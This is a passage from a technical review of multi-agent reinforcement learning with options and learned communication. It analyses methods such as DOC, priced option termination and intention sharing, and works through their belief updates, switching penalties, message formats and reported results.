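Suppose an agent broadcasts with probability 0.9 when it has found the goal and 0.1 when it hasn't. Before its decision, the others think both cases equally likely. The agent then stays silent. It would do so with probability 0.1 if it had found the goal and 0.9 if it hadn't, so by Bayes' rule the probability that it has found the goal is now

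$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.5} = 0.1$$

The others have learned almost as much as they would have from a message. If the agent has a 20 per cent chance of finding the goal on its next move, their belief that it has found the goal rises to $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.28$. If the agent then stays silent again, the belief falls to about 0.04.

How much silence reveals depends on the broadcast rule, and the message rate is a poor guide to it:

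| Broadcasts if it has found the goal | Broadcasts if it hasn't | Average message rate | Belief in "found" after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.36 |

The rules in the top three rows produce the same number of messages, but under the top rule the other agents always know whether the agent has found the goal, while under the third they know only when it broadcasts. A penalty may lead an agent to report fewer of its finds, as in the bottom row. This reduces the number of messages but also makes the agent's silences less informative.

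The common belief is meant to include this information. In Chakravorty and colleagues' update, the coordinator first revises the belief based on what the agents did or didn't broadcast, then predicts how the state will change. However, the revision as they write it only removes states that couldn't have produced the observed pattern of broadcasts and rescales the rest. This is correct for an agent that always follows a fixed rule, such as the one in the top row. But an agent with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 could be silent in either case, so the revision would remove nothing and leave the belief at 0.5.

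To get 0.1, the update has to weight each state by the probability of silence in that state:

$$b_t^{+}(s) = \frac{P(\tilde{o}_t \mid s, \omega_t)\,b_t(s)}{\sum_{s'} P(\tilde{o}_t \mid s', \omega_t)\,b_t(s')}$$

A few lines later, Chakravorty and colleagues give a formula that uses the agents' broadcast policies to calculate the probability of each pattern of broadcasts. Anyone implementing DOC with random broadcasts should use those probabilities in place of the filter.

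Each agent also needs an up-to-date copy of every other agent's broadcast rule. Suppose one agent is retrained under a higher penalty and now broadcasts only 30 per cent of the time when it has found the goal. If it stays silent, the probability that it has found the goal is 0.44, but teammates using the old rule will estimate 0.1. An auditor who interpreted the message log using the outdated rule would make the same mistake.

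### One critic and separate updates

DOC learns without a model of the environment's dynamics. At each step of training:

1. Each agent draws an action from the internal policy of its current option, and the team receives a shared reward.
2. Each agent draws a broadcast decision from the same option's broadcast policy, and each broadcast lowers the reward by the penalty.
3. The broadcasts and silences update the common belief.
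4. A central critic draws a possible joint state from the common belief and updates its estimate of how good the current options are there.
5. An agent whose option has ended picks the new option that the critic values most, while the others keep theirs.
6. Each agent adjusts its internal policy, broadcast policy and termination rule.

(The planning model differs at step 5, because there the joint option ends as soon as any agent's option does.)

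In the last step, each agent corrects the critic's guess using its own true position. Suppose the critic has sampled "agent A in the north room, agent B in the south room", but A is in the east room. A then learns from the value of "A east, B south", which combines A's true position with the critic's guess of B's.

The published pseudocode has two problems that would affect training. First, the termination update has a plus sign where the single-agent method has a minus, which is presumably a misprint. The bracketed term is never positive in this version, so the plus sign would make each option less likely to end wherever a better one is available, and agents would keep using their worst options. Second, the broadcast update needs a value that depends on whether the agent broadcast, but the critic's routine calculates a value only for states, options and actions. With that value, broadcasting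 and silence would score the same on average, and the broadcast policy would learn nothing useful.

### Four rooms and two switches

Chakravorty and colleagues built a set of small grid worlds called TEAMGrid to test DOC. They compared it with option-critic without the team features, with the standard policy-gradient methods A2C and PPO, and with A2C using a central critic, though not every method appears in every test:

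| Environment | Task | Agents | Result for DOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FourRooms | Find several hidden goals | 2 with 3 goals, 3 with 5 goals | About level with A2C |
| Switch | One agent lights a dark room so that the other can reach the goal there | 2 | Better than option-critic, the only rival tested |
| DualSwitch | Turning on a switch in one room makes a goal appear in the other | 2 | Lower than PPO but steadier, and much better than A2C and option-critic |

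Of the three environments, FourRooms is the least informative about communication. Chakravorty and colleagues suspect that A2C did about as well as DOC there because the agents can find the goals without cooperating. FourRooms is also the only environment in the three-page conference version, *Option-Critic in Cooperative Multi-agent Systems* (Chakravorty, Ward and colleagues, 2020).

Switch requires more cooperation, but DOC differs from option-critic in its common belief and central critic as well as its broadcasts, and any of these could explain why it did better. None of the methods it was compared with learns to send messages, so the results also don't show whether DOC communicates better than a system such as IC3Net. It would have been more useful to compare DOC with a version of itself that had broadcasts switched off, or one that made random broadcasts at the same rate.

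In FourRooms, Chakravorty and colleagues also varied the broadcast penalty. Raising it fiftyfold, from 0.01 to 0.5, reduced the share of steps at which one of the agents broadcast from 74 to 61 per cent, a drop of less than a fifth. That agent's average penalty per step rose from 0.007 to about 0.3. (The paper's text gives the two percentages in a confusing order, but the plot's caption confirms that a higher penalty reduced broadcasts.)

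This is a weak response in a task that may not need cooperation. The return also fell when the penalty applied, although the penalty itself may account for part of the fall. The experiment shows that the broadcast rule responds to the penalty, but not that the agents learned which broadcasts were worth sending.

Using more options raised the return in FourRooms, but it also gives an auditor more numbered options to interpret, each with its own broadcast rule.

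### What the factored belief leaves out

The common belief soon becomes too large to store. Three agents on a grid of 100 cells have a million joint positions, even before counting goals or switches. Chakravorty and colleagues therefore suggest a *factored* belief, which keeps a separate set of probabilities for each agent and multiplies them:

$$b_t(s) \approx \prod_j b_t^j(s^j)$$

The three agents now need only 300 probabilities in total. The computation for planning also grows polynomially rather than exponentially with the number of agents.

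The approximation assumes that the agents' states are independent given the common record. Suppose two agents are in different rooms, but nobody knows which is in which. The full belief assigns probability 0.5 to each of the two possible arrangements. The factored belief assigns 0.25 to each of four arrangements, including two in which both agents are in the same room. If one agent then broadcasts that it is in the left room, the full belief assigns probability 1 to the other being in the right room. The factored belief still assigns 0.5, so the other agent might send a second message to report something its teammate could have inferred.

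Chakravorty and colleagues say the belief becomes factored when agents are allowed to collide. Allowing collisions removes one link between the agents' positions, but others remain. In Switch, an agent that reaches the goal in the right-hand room probably got there because somebody turned on the light, which makes it more likely that its partner has been near the switch.

The theory also assumes that the team's reward is a sum of individual rewards, each depending only on one agent's state and action. In FourRooms, according to the conference version, the agents collect their reward when they have uncovered all the targets, so whether one agent's find earns the reward depends on what the others have already found.

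### The value of a message disappears from the critic

The critic's handling of uncertainty is a more serious difficulty for a system that learns when to communicate. The critic calculates the value of each joint state as if the team could see it, then averages those values over the common belief. When an option ends, the formula uses the best new option for each possible state, although a real team has to choose an option before it knows which state it is in.

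Suppose agent B must either help A search or move on to another goal, and A is equally likely to have found the current goal or not:

| B's next option | If A has found the goal | If A hasn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help A | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Move on | 10 | 4 | 7 |

Without a message, B should move on, which is worth 7. If A tells B what has happened, B can move on in one case and help in the other, which is worth 9. The message is therefore worth 2. But the critic's formula takes the 10 from one column and the 8 from the other whether or not A broadcasts, so it always gives 9.

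Taken literally, the formula gives a broadcast no value for helping the team choose, so any penalty would make silence score higher. The agents in FourRooms still broadcast at 61 per cent of steps, perhaps because training hadn't finished or because the neural network in the experiments assigned value to broadcasts for some other reason. That figure therefore isn't a reliable measure of how often a message's benefit exceeded its penalty. The planning theorem avoids this problem because its coordinator must choose using the whole belief.

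### Local optima and the claim of convergence

Chakravorty and colleagues claim that DOC converges to the optimal value, $Q^*$. But in one of their lemmas, they conclude only that the agents' separate updates lead to a local optimum, which is a set of policies that no small change can improve.

A local optimum can be much worse than the best solution. Suppose two agents earn 5 if they both go to a northern goal, 10 if they both go to a southern one and nothing if they split up. If each currently goes north 90 per cent of the time, an agent earns $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$ on average by going north, but only $0.1 \times 10 = 1$ by going south. Both agents therefore learn to go north even more often, and the team ends up with 5. It would have reached 10 if both had started out going south more than a third of the time.

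The lemma relies on *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* (Peshkin, Kim and colleagues, 2000), which relates such outcomes to Nash equilibria. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing only its own policy, and in a strict one, any such change makes things worse. Peshkin and colleagues prove that every strict Nash equilibrium is a local optimum, which covers the two agents stuck on the northern goal. They also prove that some local optima are not Nash equilibria. In those cases an agent could do better by changing only its own policy, but the change is too large for gradient descent to find step by step.

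The lemma and the claim are consistent if $Q^*$ means the best value the team can get by choosing among a *given* set of options. The proof draws on a result by Sutton and colleagues about learning the values of fixed options. Once DOC's options stop changing, the critic could learn the best way to choose among them, provided the agents keep trying every action in every state. If all the learned options lead north, that best value is 5. In their conclusion, Chakravorty and colleagues again say that DOC results in local optima.

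The proof of even this narrower claim needs repair. It begins by stating that the critic's error is smaller than any positive number, which is what it is supposed to prove. A better proof would start from the critic's current largest error and show that each update shrinks it on average. The existing proof also treats the critic as a table with an entry for every state, but the experiments used a neural network.

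### Recent skills that last a single step

*Inter-Agent Relative Representations for Multi-Agent Option Discovery* (2025) looks for joint options in how the agents' states relate to each other, such as which player holds the ball and how the players line up. This is partly to limit the number of candidates, since a method that finds two options per joint state would produce 20,000 for two agents on a grid of 100 cells. The paper concentrates on coordination rather than on a rule for sending messages. However, an option such as "line up with your teammate" requires an agent to know where its teammate is, so agents with a partial view might need to communicate more while following it.

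*Learning Communication Skills in Multi-task Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2026) uses the word "skill" differently. Its system, MCS, learns one way of communicating that works across several tasks with different numbers of agents. At every step, each agent turns its current observation into a message of ten numbers. These skills have no start set, duration or termination rule, so they are not options.

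MCS prunes messages with a fixed threshold, usually 0.5. A network scores each possible message from one agent to another between 0 and 1, and messages that score below the threshold have no effect on the receiver. The score depends on both agents' messages, so the system must collect both before it can discard one, much as Kaman's gate needs both agents' beliefs. The pruning spares the receiver irrelevant input, but it may save little bandwidth.

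During training, another network predicts each sender's action from its message, and the message encoder learns to make these predictions more accurate. The messages should therefore carry some information about the sender's current action, but unlike an option's name, they may not indicate its next several steps.

Zhu and colleagues compared MCS with two systems that also train on several tasks but don't communicate, DT2GS and RIT. These are the average win rates in five groups of tasks:

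| Tasks | MCS | Better of DT2GS and RIT |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting objects, two agents | 98% | 99% (RIT) |
| Collecting objects, three agents | 98% | 83% (RIT) |
| StarCraft, marines | 68% | 69% (DT2GS) |
| StarCraft, stalkers and zealots | 91% | 41% (RIT) |
| Football | 78% | 67% (DT2GS) |

The lead with stalkers and zealots is large. The football result is less certain, because it comes from four training runs and the two systems' confidence intervals overlap. Two other systems that communicate, TGCNet and MAIC, averaged no more than 6 per cent in any group. Zhu and colleagues attribute this partly to how those systems train, so the comparison is weak evidence of whose messages are better.

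It is also hard to tell how much of MCS's success comes from communicating, because Zhu and colleagues kept the messages in every version when they removed the pruning and the action-guessing network, separately and together. Removing the pruning lowered performance in four of the five groups, which suggests that irrelevant messages can hurt even when they carry no penalty. Raising the threshold to 0.9 helped the marines but lowered performance in three other groups, so a threshold that suits one task may block useful messages in another.

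## Setting a price on changing course

An agent's announced option helps other agents only while the agent keeps to it. Suppose taxi A is driving towards a passenger when taxi B, which is closer to that passenger, picks up its own and then heads for A's. If A must finish every trip it starts, as Ghavamzadeh and Mahadevan's taxis must, it will drive on to an empty square. If A may change its option at any step, it can turn away at once. But if A changes its option whenever another looks slightly better, B can't plan around what A announces.

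Han, Böhmer and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-agent Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Termination*, describe this as a conflict between *flexibility*, how quickly an agent changes its option when the situation changes, and *predictability*, how closely it keeps to the option it has announced. When they cut off every option in a taxi task after a fixed number of steps, shorter limits gave higher rewards, so finishing every option can reduce the reward. An agent can instead pick the best option again at every step. This works well for an agent on its own, but in a team its announcement can be out of date by the time it arrives. Han and colleagues let agents switch at any step but penalize them for switching.

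### Messages that arrive one step late

A team could avoid clashes by choosing everyone's options together, but with ten options and five agents it would have to compare 100,000 combinations. In Han and colleagues' system, each agent compares only its own ten, given what the others were doing one step ago. Agent $j$ picks the option $o^j$ with the highest value of

$$Q^j(s_t,\, \mathbf{o}^{-j}_{t-1},\, o^j)$$

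Here $s_t$ is the current state and $\mathbf{o}^{-j}_{t-1}$ lists the other agents' options at the previous step. An agent broadcasts only when it has switched to a new option. Every agent sees the whole grid, including where the others are, so the messages add only information about the others' intentions. There is no separate penalty for sending a message.

The calculation is exact if no other agent changes its option at step $t$. When one does, the rest use outdated information. Suppose two taxis have both announced passenger P, and each would rather go to Q than compete for P. Each reads the other's last announcement, switches to Q, and finds out one step later that the other has also switched. If both then switch back to P, they will be competing for the same passenger again.

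### Ending an option as a choice

Han and colleagues replace the termination rule with one extra choice, $T$, which the agent can make at any step. Its value is that of the best option available, less a price $\delta$:

$$Q^j(s_t, \mathbf{o}^{-j}_{t-1}, T) = \max_{o'} Q^j(s_t, \mathbf{o}^{-j}_{t-1}, o') - \delta$$

The agent ends its option if ending it is worth more than carrying on. With $\delta = 0.1$, the best alternative therefore has to be worth over 0.1 more than the current option. If the current option is worth 5.00 and the best alternative is worth 5.08, ending is worth 4.98, so the agent carries on and sends nothing. If the best alternative is worth 5.30, ending is worth 5.20, so the agent switches and announces its new option.

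The price also affects which option an agent picks in the first place. The value of following an option $o$ is

$$Q^j(s_t, \mathbf{o}^{-j}_{t-1}, o) = E\left[r_t + \gamma \max_{o' \in \{o,\,T\}} Q^j(s_{t+1}, \mathbf{o}^{-j}_t, o')\right]$$

The maximum is taken over two choices for the next step, continuing the option or ending it. If the agent expects to end the option later, the future penalty lowers the option's value now. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a penalty of 0.1, an option that the agent will certainly have to replace in three steps loses $0.729 \times 0.1$, or about 0.07. The agent therefore tends to prefer options it can keep.

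As the equations are written, an agent can leave an option only through $T$, so it incurs the penalty both when it abandons an option early and when it has reached its destination and merely needs a new one.

The extra choice is easy to learn. Its value depends only on the values of the options in the current state, so the agent can update it at every step, whichever option it is following. The agent also updates every option that would have made the same move. For example, after a step north, it updates the options for all the destinations for which it would have gone north.

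### How long an announcement holds

Han and colleagues compared this priced rule with *free switching*, in which the agent takes the best option at every step, and with *natural termination*, in which it always finishes. They measured predictability as the share of steps at which agents in a team of taxis changed their options. For flexibility, they put a new passenger near a single taxi in each of 100 episodes and counted the steps until it changed its option. The third column of the table is calculated from the second:

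| Rule | Steps with a change of option | Announcement still holds after three steps | Change at the first step after the new passenger | Average steps to the first change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priced termination | 24.1% | 44% | 63% | 1.61 |
| Free switching | 59.9% | 6% | 77% | 1.15 |
| Natural termination | 10.9% | 71% | 3% | 6.86 |

The calculation assumes an agent is equally likely to change its option at every step, whatever it did before. With a penalty for changing options, the chance of three steps without a change is $0.759^3$, or 0.44. The taxi with the penalty reacted less than half a step later than the one without it, but its announcements were about seven times as likely to last three steps.

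The assumption is crude, because taxis penalised for changing options did so at 28.1 per cent of steps when a passenger was within four cells and at 16.8 per cent when none was. The chance that an announcement lasts three steps is therefore about 37 per cent near a passenger and 58 per cent elsewhere. The assumption fits natural termination worst, because a taxi that has just begun a nine-step trip is certain to continue for the next three steps.

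The same rates give a rough idea of how often the one-step delay does harm. In a team of five, an agent's information is fully up to date only if none of the other four has just switched, which happens at about 33 per cent of steps with the switching penalty, 63 per cent with natural termination and 3 per cent with free switching. Because an agent sends a message only after a change, the penalty also reduces the number of messages by about 60 per cent compared with free switching.

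The reaction times should be compared with how soon each taxi would switch by chance. A taxi that switches at 59.9 per cent of steps would take 1.67 steps on average to switch again even if it never noticed the new passenger, so its time of 1.15 steps is only partly a reaction. The taxi penalised for switching would take 4.15 steps by chance but took 1.61, which is much clearer evidence that it noticed. These chance figures are approximate because the switching rates come from teams and the reaction times from a taxi working alone. Any change of option also counts as a reaction, even one that leads away from the new passenger.

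Free-switching taxis changed options at 59.9 per cent of steps overall, which looks wrong because the overall rate should lie between the rates near a passenger (57.9 per cent) and far from one (52.8 per cent). Steps with no passengers left might explain the discrepancy if they count only towards the overall rate.

Han and colleagues suggest that priced taxis may avoid changing course when they are far from passengers so that they don't disrupt the other taxis' plans. A simpler explanation is that the options differ little in value when passengers are far away, so the gap between them rarely exceeds the price. Repeating the near and far measurements with a single taxi, which has no others to disrupt, would help separate the two explanations.

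### What the price adds to the reward

In the taxi task, an agent earns 1 for reaching a passenger. In the pursuit task, two or three agents have to surround a prey together, and each of them earns 1. Every step costs 0.01. Han and colleagues also trained silent agents, which neither send nor receive announcements. These are the average rewards after training:

| Task and grid | Announcing, δ = 0.1 | Announcing, δ = 0 | Announcing, free switching | Announcing, natural termination | Silent, δ = 0.1 | Silent, free switching |
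|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, 5 agents, 19×19 | 7.89 | 6.58 | 6.62 | −0.32 | 7.11 | 6.08 |
| Taxi, 5 agents, 25×25 | 5.75 | 3.28 | 3.23 | −0.94 | 5.09 | 2.79 |
| Taxi, 10 agents, 19×19 | 15.29 | 11.81 | 12.39 | 0.52 | 12.02 | 9.06 |
| Pursuit in twos, 3 agents, 16×16 | 10.24 | 6.73 | 7.36 | 5.47 | −1.57 | −2.12 |
| Pursuit in twos, 3 agents, 19×19 | 9.30 | 4.07 | 3.74 | −1.82 | −2.29 | −2.49 |
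| Pursuit in twos, 10 agents, 19×19 | 12.50 | 5.38 | 4.65 | −1.42 | −0.84 | −1.64 |
| Pursuit in threes, 3 agents, 10×10 | 6.71 | 5.53 | 5.89 | −3.77 | −1.62 | −2.13 |
| Pursuit in threes, 3 agents, 16×16, longer capture range | 10.38 | 6.54 | 6.40 | 5.20 | −0.59 | −0.42 |

Removing the price while keeping the rest of the method lowers the reward in every row, from 12.50 to 5.38 in one pursuit task. This is good evidence that the price matters, and not just the extra choice $T$. With $\delta = 0$, the rule is nearly the same as free switching, so the gaps between those two columns, at most 0.73, give a rough idea of the noise. Agents with the price beat the better of the two by at least 0.82, and usually by much more. All the agents also trained with a random termination rate that Han and colleagues had tuned for free switching, which should have favoured that method.

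The penalty for changing course also helps agents that make no announcements, so it doesn't always work by making announcements reliable. In the taxi tasks, it adds about as much reward for silent agents as for announcing ones. On the 25×25 grid, it raises the silent taxis' reward by 2.30 and the announcing taxis' by about 2.5. With the penalty in place, announcements add only 0.66 on that grid. The penalty probably helps because it stops a taxi from wavering between two passengers of nearly equal value, which wastes steps even if nobody is listening.

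The results for pursuit in pairs fit Han and colleagues' explanation much better. With three agents on the 19×19 grid, the penalty for changing course adds 0.20 for silent agents and more than 5 for agents that make announcements. An agent that abandons its prey also strands its partner, so a reliable announcement is more useful.

Natural termination did badly in most tasks, partly because agents reacted slowly and partly because they could overshoot their targets. The options lead to landmarks three cells apart, and a passenger may stand between them, so a taxi that always finishes its option can drive past the passenger it was trying to reach. When agents could catch prey from further away, precision mattered less and natural termination scored 5.20, not far below free switching at 6.40.

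### Options that last one step or a whole episode

Han and colleagues' agents didn't have to learn their options, because a separate network had already learned to drive to each landmark. When agents learn their options from the task reward, as in option-critic, a penalty for changing course can also stop the options from shrinking to a single step. Bacon and colleagues expected them to shrink, since single actions are enough to solve any fully observed task. In their Atari experiments, they added a margin of 0.01 to the termination update to make the options last longer.

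Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, turned this margin into a *deliberation cost*. They start from the idea that choosing an option takes computation, while following one takes very little. Each termination therefore lowers the reward by $\eta$, and the termination update becomes

$$\vartheta \leftarrow \vartheta - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \beta_\omega(s')}{\partial \vartheta}\,\big(Q(s',\omega) - V(s') + \eta\big)$$

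With the same numbers, if the current option is worth 5.00 and the best one 5.08, the bracket is −0.08 without the cost, so training makes the current option more likely to end. With $\eta = 0.1$, the bracket is 0.02 and training makes it less likely to end. If the best option is worth 5.30, the bracket is negative even with the cost, so the current option still becomes more likely to end. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) also describes $\eta$ as how much better a new option must be to replace the current one. The main difference from Han and colleagues' rule is that $\eta$ gradually changes the probability that an option ends during training, while $\delta$ enters a direct comparison at every step.

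Harb and colleagues tested the penalty for ending an option on four Atari games. Without it, the probability of termination soon rose to 100 per cent. An agent trained with the penalty on Amidar, a game played on a grid of paths, kept the same option along whole stretches of path and ended it mainly at junctions. They point out that longer options also make intentions easier to communicate, because an agent can send an option's identifier instead of the details.

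The benefit of longer options is less clear for an agent that works alone. In *When Do Options Help?*, Liu and Jing (2026) prove that if an agent uses the same values to end options and to choose them, a termination rule trained only on reward ends every option after one step, so the rule contributes nothing. In a version of the four-rooms task, going from one option to eight cut the expected number of steps to the goal from about 963 to 117. When Liu and Jing forced every option to end after one step, the eight-option agent still needed only about 123. Almost all the benefit of extra options came from having several policies that failed in different places, not from persisting with an option. Liu and Jing call deliberation costs stopgaps and leave open whether anyone can prove that they help.

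Their argument covers a single agent, with no teammates relying on its announcements. In a team, an agent's persistence can be valuable even if it doesn't benefit that agent. The pursuit results support this, though only for predefined options on small grids.

Options can also degenerate the other way, with a single option running the whole task. *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (2020) describes how this happens when training keeps updating whichever option currently looks best in a state and the rest stay dormant. The agent's announcement of its option would then hold for the entire episode but be useless to the other agents, since it would be the same whatever the agent was about to do. A high persistence rate is therefore meaningful only if the agent uses several options that lead to different behaviour.

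A badly designed cost can push options in this direction. Leal, Melchiades and Ramos (2025), in *A Flexible Approach to Deliberation Cost in the Option-Critic Architecture*, use a cost that falls the longer an option has lasted. Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, tested this cost in the four-rooms task over ten training runs. Options lasted 27 steps on average, and the agent switched about once per episode. But it needed 69 steps to reach the goal, compared with 27 for option-critic with no cost.

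Ammoura and colleagues propose a cost that depends on the values of the options:

$$C = \max\big(0,\; Q(\text{current option}) - Q(\text{best alternative})\big)$$

Their agent needed 19 steps in the four rooms. In a pinball maze, it reached the goal in 52 per cent of the first ten episodes after the goal moved, compared with 18 per cent for an agent with a fixed cost. The results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 27 and 38 percentage points.

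This penalty suits an agent working alone better than one that makes announcements. If the current option is worth 5.00 and the alternative 5.08, the penalty is zero, so the agent is free to switch. Han and colleagues' penalty is meant to prevent such switches, which gain the agent little and make its last announcement false.

*The Termination Critic* (2019) instead trains options to end in predictable places. That could make announcements more informative, since the other agents would know where the sender is likely to finish. This training wouldn't stop an agent from abandoning an option halfway, so a team might also need a penalty for changing course.

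### Choosing the price

The value of $\delta$ is easier to judge in the units of the task. In Han and colleagues' tasks, $\delta = 0.1$ equals ten steps of travel or a tenth of a passenger. Leaving discounting aside, a taxi should therefore ignore an alternative that saves five steps and take one that saves thirty.

A sensible starting point is to set the penalty for switching to the average harm a switch does to the other agents. Each agent in these tasks earns its own reward, so it otherwise has little incentive to avoid a switch that sends another taxi the wrong way. If a switch makes the other agents waste an average of ten steps in total, it lowers the team's reward by 0.1, and a penalty of about 0.1 would account for that. A builder could estimate the harm in a simulator by picking moments when an agent values two options almost equally, running the episode once with a switch and once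 without, and comparing the other agents' rewards.

The right price also depends on the size of the rewards. Harb and colleagues found that the effect of $\eta$ depends on its ratio to the state values. If a builder raises every reward tenfold, the gap between 5.00 and 5.08 becomes 0.8, and a price of 0.1 no longer prevents the switch, so the price has to rise tenfold to have the same effect.

Choosing the price still requires trying several values, because performance doesn't change smoothly with it. In the game Asterix, one version of Harb and colleagues' method scored 1,950 with no price, 8,700 at $\eta = 0.025$ and 2,450 at $\eta = 0.03$. That last drop may be partly noise, which is a reason to repeat each setting. Han and colleagues report few values. A shorter version of their paper uses 0.15 for the taxi learning curves and 0.1 for pursuit, so their results don't show how high the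 price can go before it does harm.

If the price is too low, agents change options about as often as with free switching, and many of the changes bring only tiny gains. Agents that act on announcements then do little better than agents that never hear any. Logging the gap between the best option and the current one at each step helps in choosing the price. If most gaps are below 0.05 and a disappearing passenger creates a gap of 0.4, a price between the two would block the small changes and allow the important one.

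If the penalty for changing course is too high, agents stick to their announced plans after those plans are out of date. Taxis keep driving towards passengers who have gone, and take nearly as long to react as under natural termination, or longer. Since the penalty applies even on arrival, an agent may also wait at its destination because no other option is worth the penalty for leaving. The change rate alone can't distinguish this from good planning, as both produce few changes. Han and colleagues' test with a new passenger can, and an auditor could use the same pair of measurements.

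Early in training, the agent's estimates may differ by less than the switching penalty $\delta$, so it would hardly ever switch and would learn little about the alternatives. Han and colleagues' agents avoid this because, while exploring, they end options at random half the time, regardless of $\delta$. A builder who trains without such exploration could start with $\delta = 0$ and raise it once the estimates have settled.

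## Choosing what the message says

Han and colleagues' taxis announce options that lead to fixed landmarks, so anyone with a list of the landmarks can understand them. Agents can also send what they see, what they expect to happen, or a code they learned in training. The table lists the main choices, roughly from easiest to hardest for an outsider to understand. The message sizes come from the systems below or from simple arithmetic.

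| Content | How agents learn it | Example of its size | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of an option | A designer fixes the names, and agents learn when to use them | 3 bits for six names | The route, and how far along it the agent is |
| Ordinary language | Agents imitate example descriptions | A few words | Anything the vocabulary doesn't cover |
| Raw observation | The sender learns nothing, and the receiver learns to use it | 98 bits for a 7×7 view with four kinds of cell | What the sender will do next |
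| Predicted plan | The sender learns to predict its next steps and compress them | 24 bits, or 3 to 5 numbers | Later changes of plan |
| Learned symbol | Reward or a second training goal settles the meaning | 1 to 10 bits | Whatever training gave no reason to include |
| Continuous vector | The receiver's errors correct the sender | 4,096 bits for 128 numbers | Possibly very little, but it comes without a key |

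### A name and a number

"GetB" and "option 3" are equally short messages, but only "GetB" names a goal. Training doesn't favor any particular numbering of the learned options. If options 3 and 5 swapped numbers in every agent's network, the team would earn the same reward. With eight options there are 40,320 equally good numberings, and the random starting weights largely determine which one a team ends up with. An auditor can watch option 3 and find that it usually ends at the north door, but has to repeat the work after the next training run.

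*Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Ahilan and Dayan, 2019) uses rewards to tie a manager's messages to a worker's behaviour. The manager can see which landmark is the target but can't move, so it sends the name of a landmark to a worker that can move but doesn't know the target. Under a rule written by the designer, the worker's reward rises as it gets closer to the named landmark. Only the manager earns the reward for the real task, so the worker does best by going where the manager sends it, even if the manager has picked the wrong landmark.

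Ahilan and Dayan compared this with two methods that leave the agents to work out a code from a shared reward. MADDPG uses a central critic in training and DDPG doesn't. These are the average rewards per episode after 100,000 episodes of training:

| Workers | Landmarks | Named goals | MADDPG | DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −6.63 | −6.58 | −14.26 |
| 1 | 6 | −6.91 | −6.69 | −18.10 |
| 1 | 12 | −7.79 | −15.96 | −19.32 |
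| 3 | 6 | −7.10 | −11.13 | −18.90 |
| 5 | 6 | −7.17 | −18.47 | −19.73 |
| 10 | 6 | −8.96 | −19.80 | −21.19 |

In the two smallest tasks, named goals earned 0.05 and 0.22 less reward than MADDPG, though the 0.05 difference is within the margin of error. In the larger tasks, they earned between 4 and 11 more.

The names may not explain all of the improvement. The workers practised for 10,000 episodes before the manager began to learn, and the manager had to keep each goal for eight of an episode's 25 steps. Each worker also had its own reward, which made it easier to tell whether its moves had helped. MADDPG had none of these advantages and might have caught up with longer training. The designer also had to know beforehand that a useful goal in this task is a landmark.

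### Messages in words

Agents need examples of ordinary language to use it. Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wrote a small program to supply these examples. In one task, predators search a grid for prey and see only the 5×5 area around them. The program turns each view into a short phrase that gives the rough position of any visible prey, using words such as "North" and "Center".

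The sender learns to produce the same phrase from the same view. Its training loss for each word is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the correct word, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11. A second loss trains the network that reads messages to give similar vectors to a phrase and the view it describes, and dissimilar vectors to a phrase and any other view. At the same time, the agents learn the hunting task by reinforcement learning.

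Li and colleagues' 2024 language-grounded method keeps messages as vectors. According to Wittner, it adds a supervised signal during training that moves the learned messages towards natural language, so that people can interpret them. Toquebiau and colleagues built a rival system on this idea. A pretrained language encoder turns the description of each view into a vector, and the sender learns to keep its message close to that vector.

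An auditor could translate such a message by finding the nearest phrase, but the translation might be incomplete. Two messages can both be nearest to "prey in the North" and still differ slightly, and the receiver might have learned to act on the difference. This can't happen if the agents send the words themselves.

Toquebiau and colleagues report that agents using language outperformed agents with emergent codes on several tasks. But they deliberately restricted the language to things that matter for the task, so the example descriptions used in training also taught the agents what to report. Agents that invented their own code had to learn this from the reward. The comparison method based on Li and colleagues' work had the same descriptions during training, so it is a better test of whether the words themselves help.

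The phrases give a rough direction rather than an exact cell, and describe what the sender sees rather than what it will do. Someone also has to write a new program for each task.

### From observations to plans

Chakravorty and colleagues' agents broadcast their raw observations, so a receiver still has to guess the sender's next move. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) describes a similar limit for agents that exchange their last action and an internal summary of the state. An agent can use its teammates' past actions and beliefs, but not their next actions.

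Kim, Park and Sung (2021), in *Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that the content of messages matters a good deal. They tested agents that send their observation and action in three kinds of task: hunting, covering landmarks and crossing a road junction. These agents did about as well as agents that send nothing, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the messages arriving a step late. In the hunting task, every predator could also already see all the other predators and all the prey, so messages could add little. The junction result is more surprising, because an observation in that task includes the sender's route, which the other agents can't see.

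Their own method, intention sharing, sends a summary of what the agent expects to do. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It predicts the other agents' actions from its own observation.
2. It predicts how its observation will change, given those actions and its own.
3. It feeds the predicted observation into its own policy to get its next action.
4. It repeats this until it has a trajectory of five steps, of which the first is the real present.
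5. It combines the five steps into one message.

The message is a weighted sum:

$$m = \sum_{h=1}^{5} \alpha_h v_h$$

Here $v_h$ is a short vector computed from step $h$, and the weights $\alpha_h$ add up to 1. The weights depend on the messages the agent has just received, so it can emphasise a different part of its plan after hearing from the others. The two predictors learn from the difference between their predictions and what happened. The rest of the message network learns from the effect of its messages on all the agents' policies.

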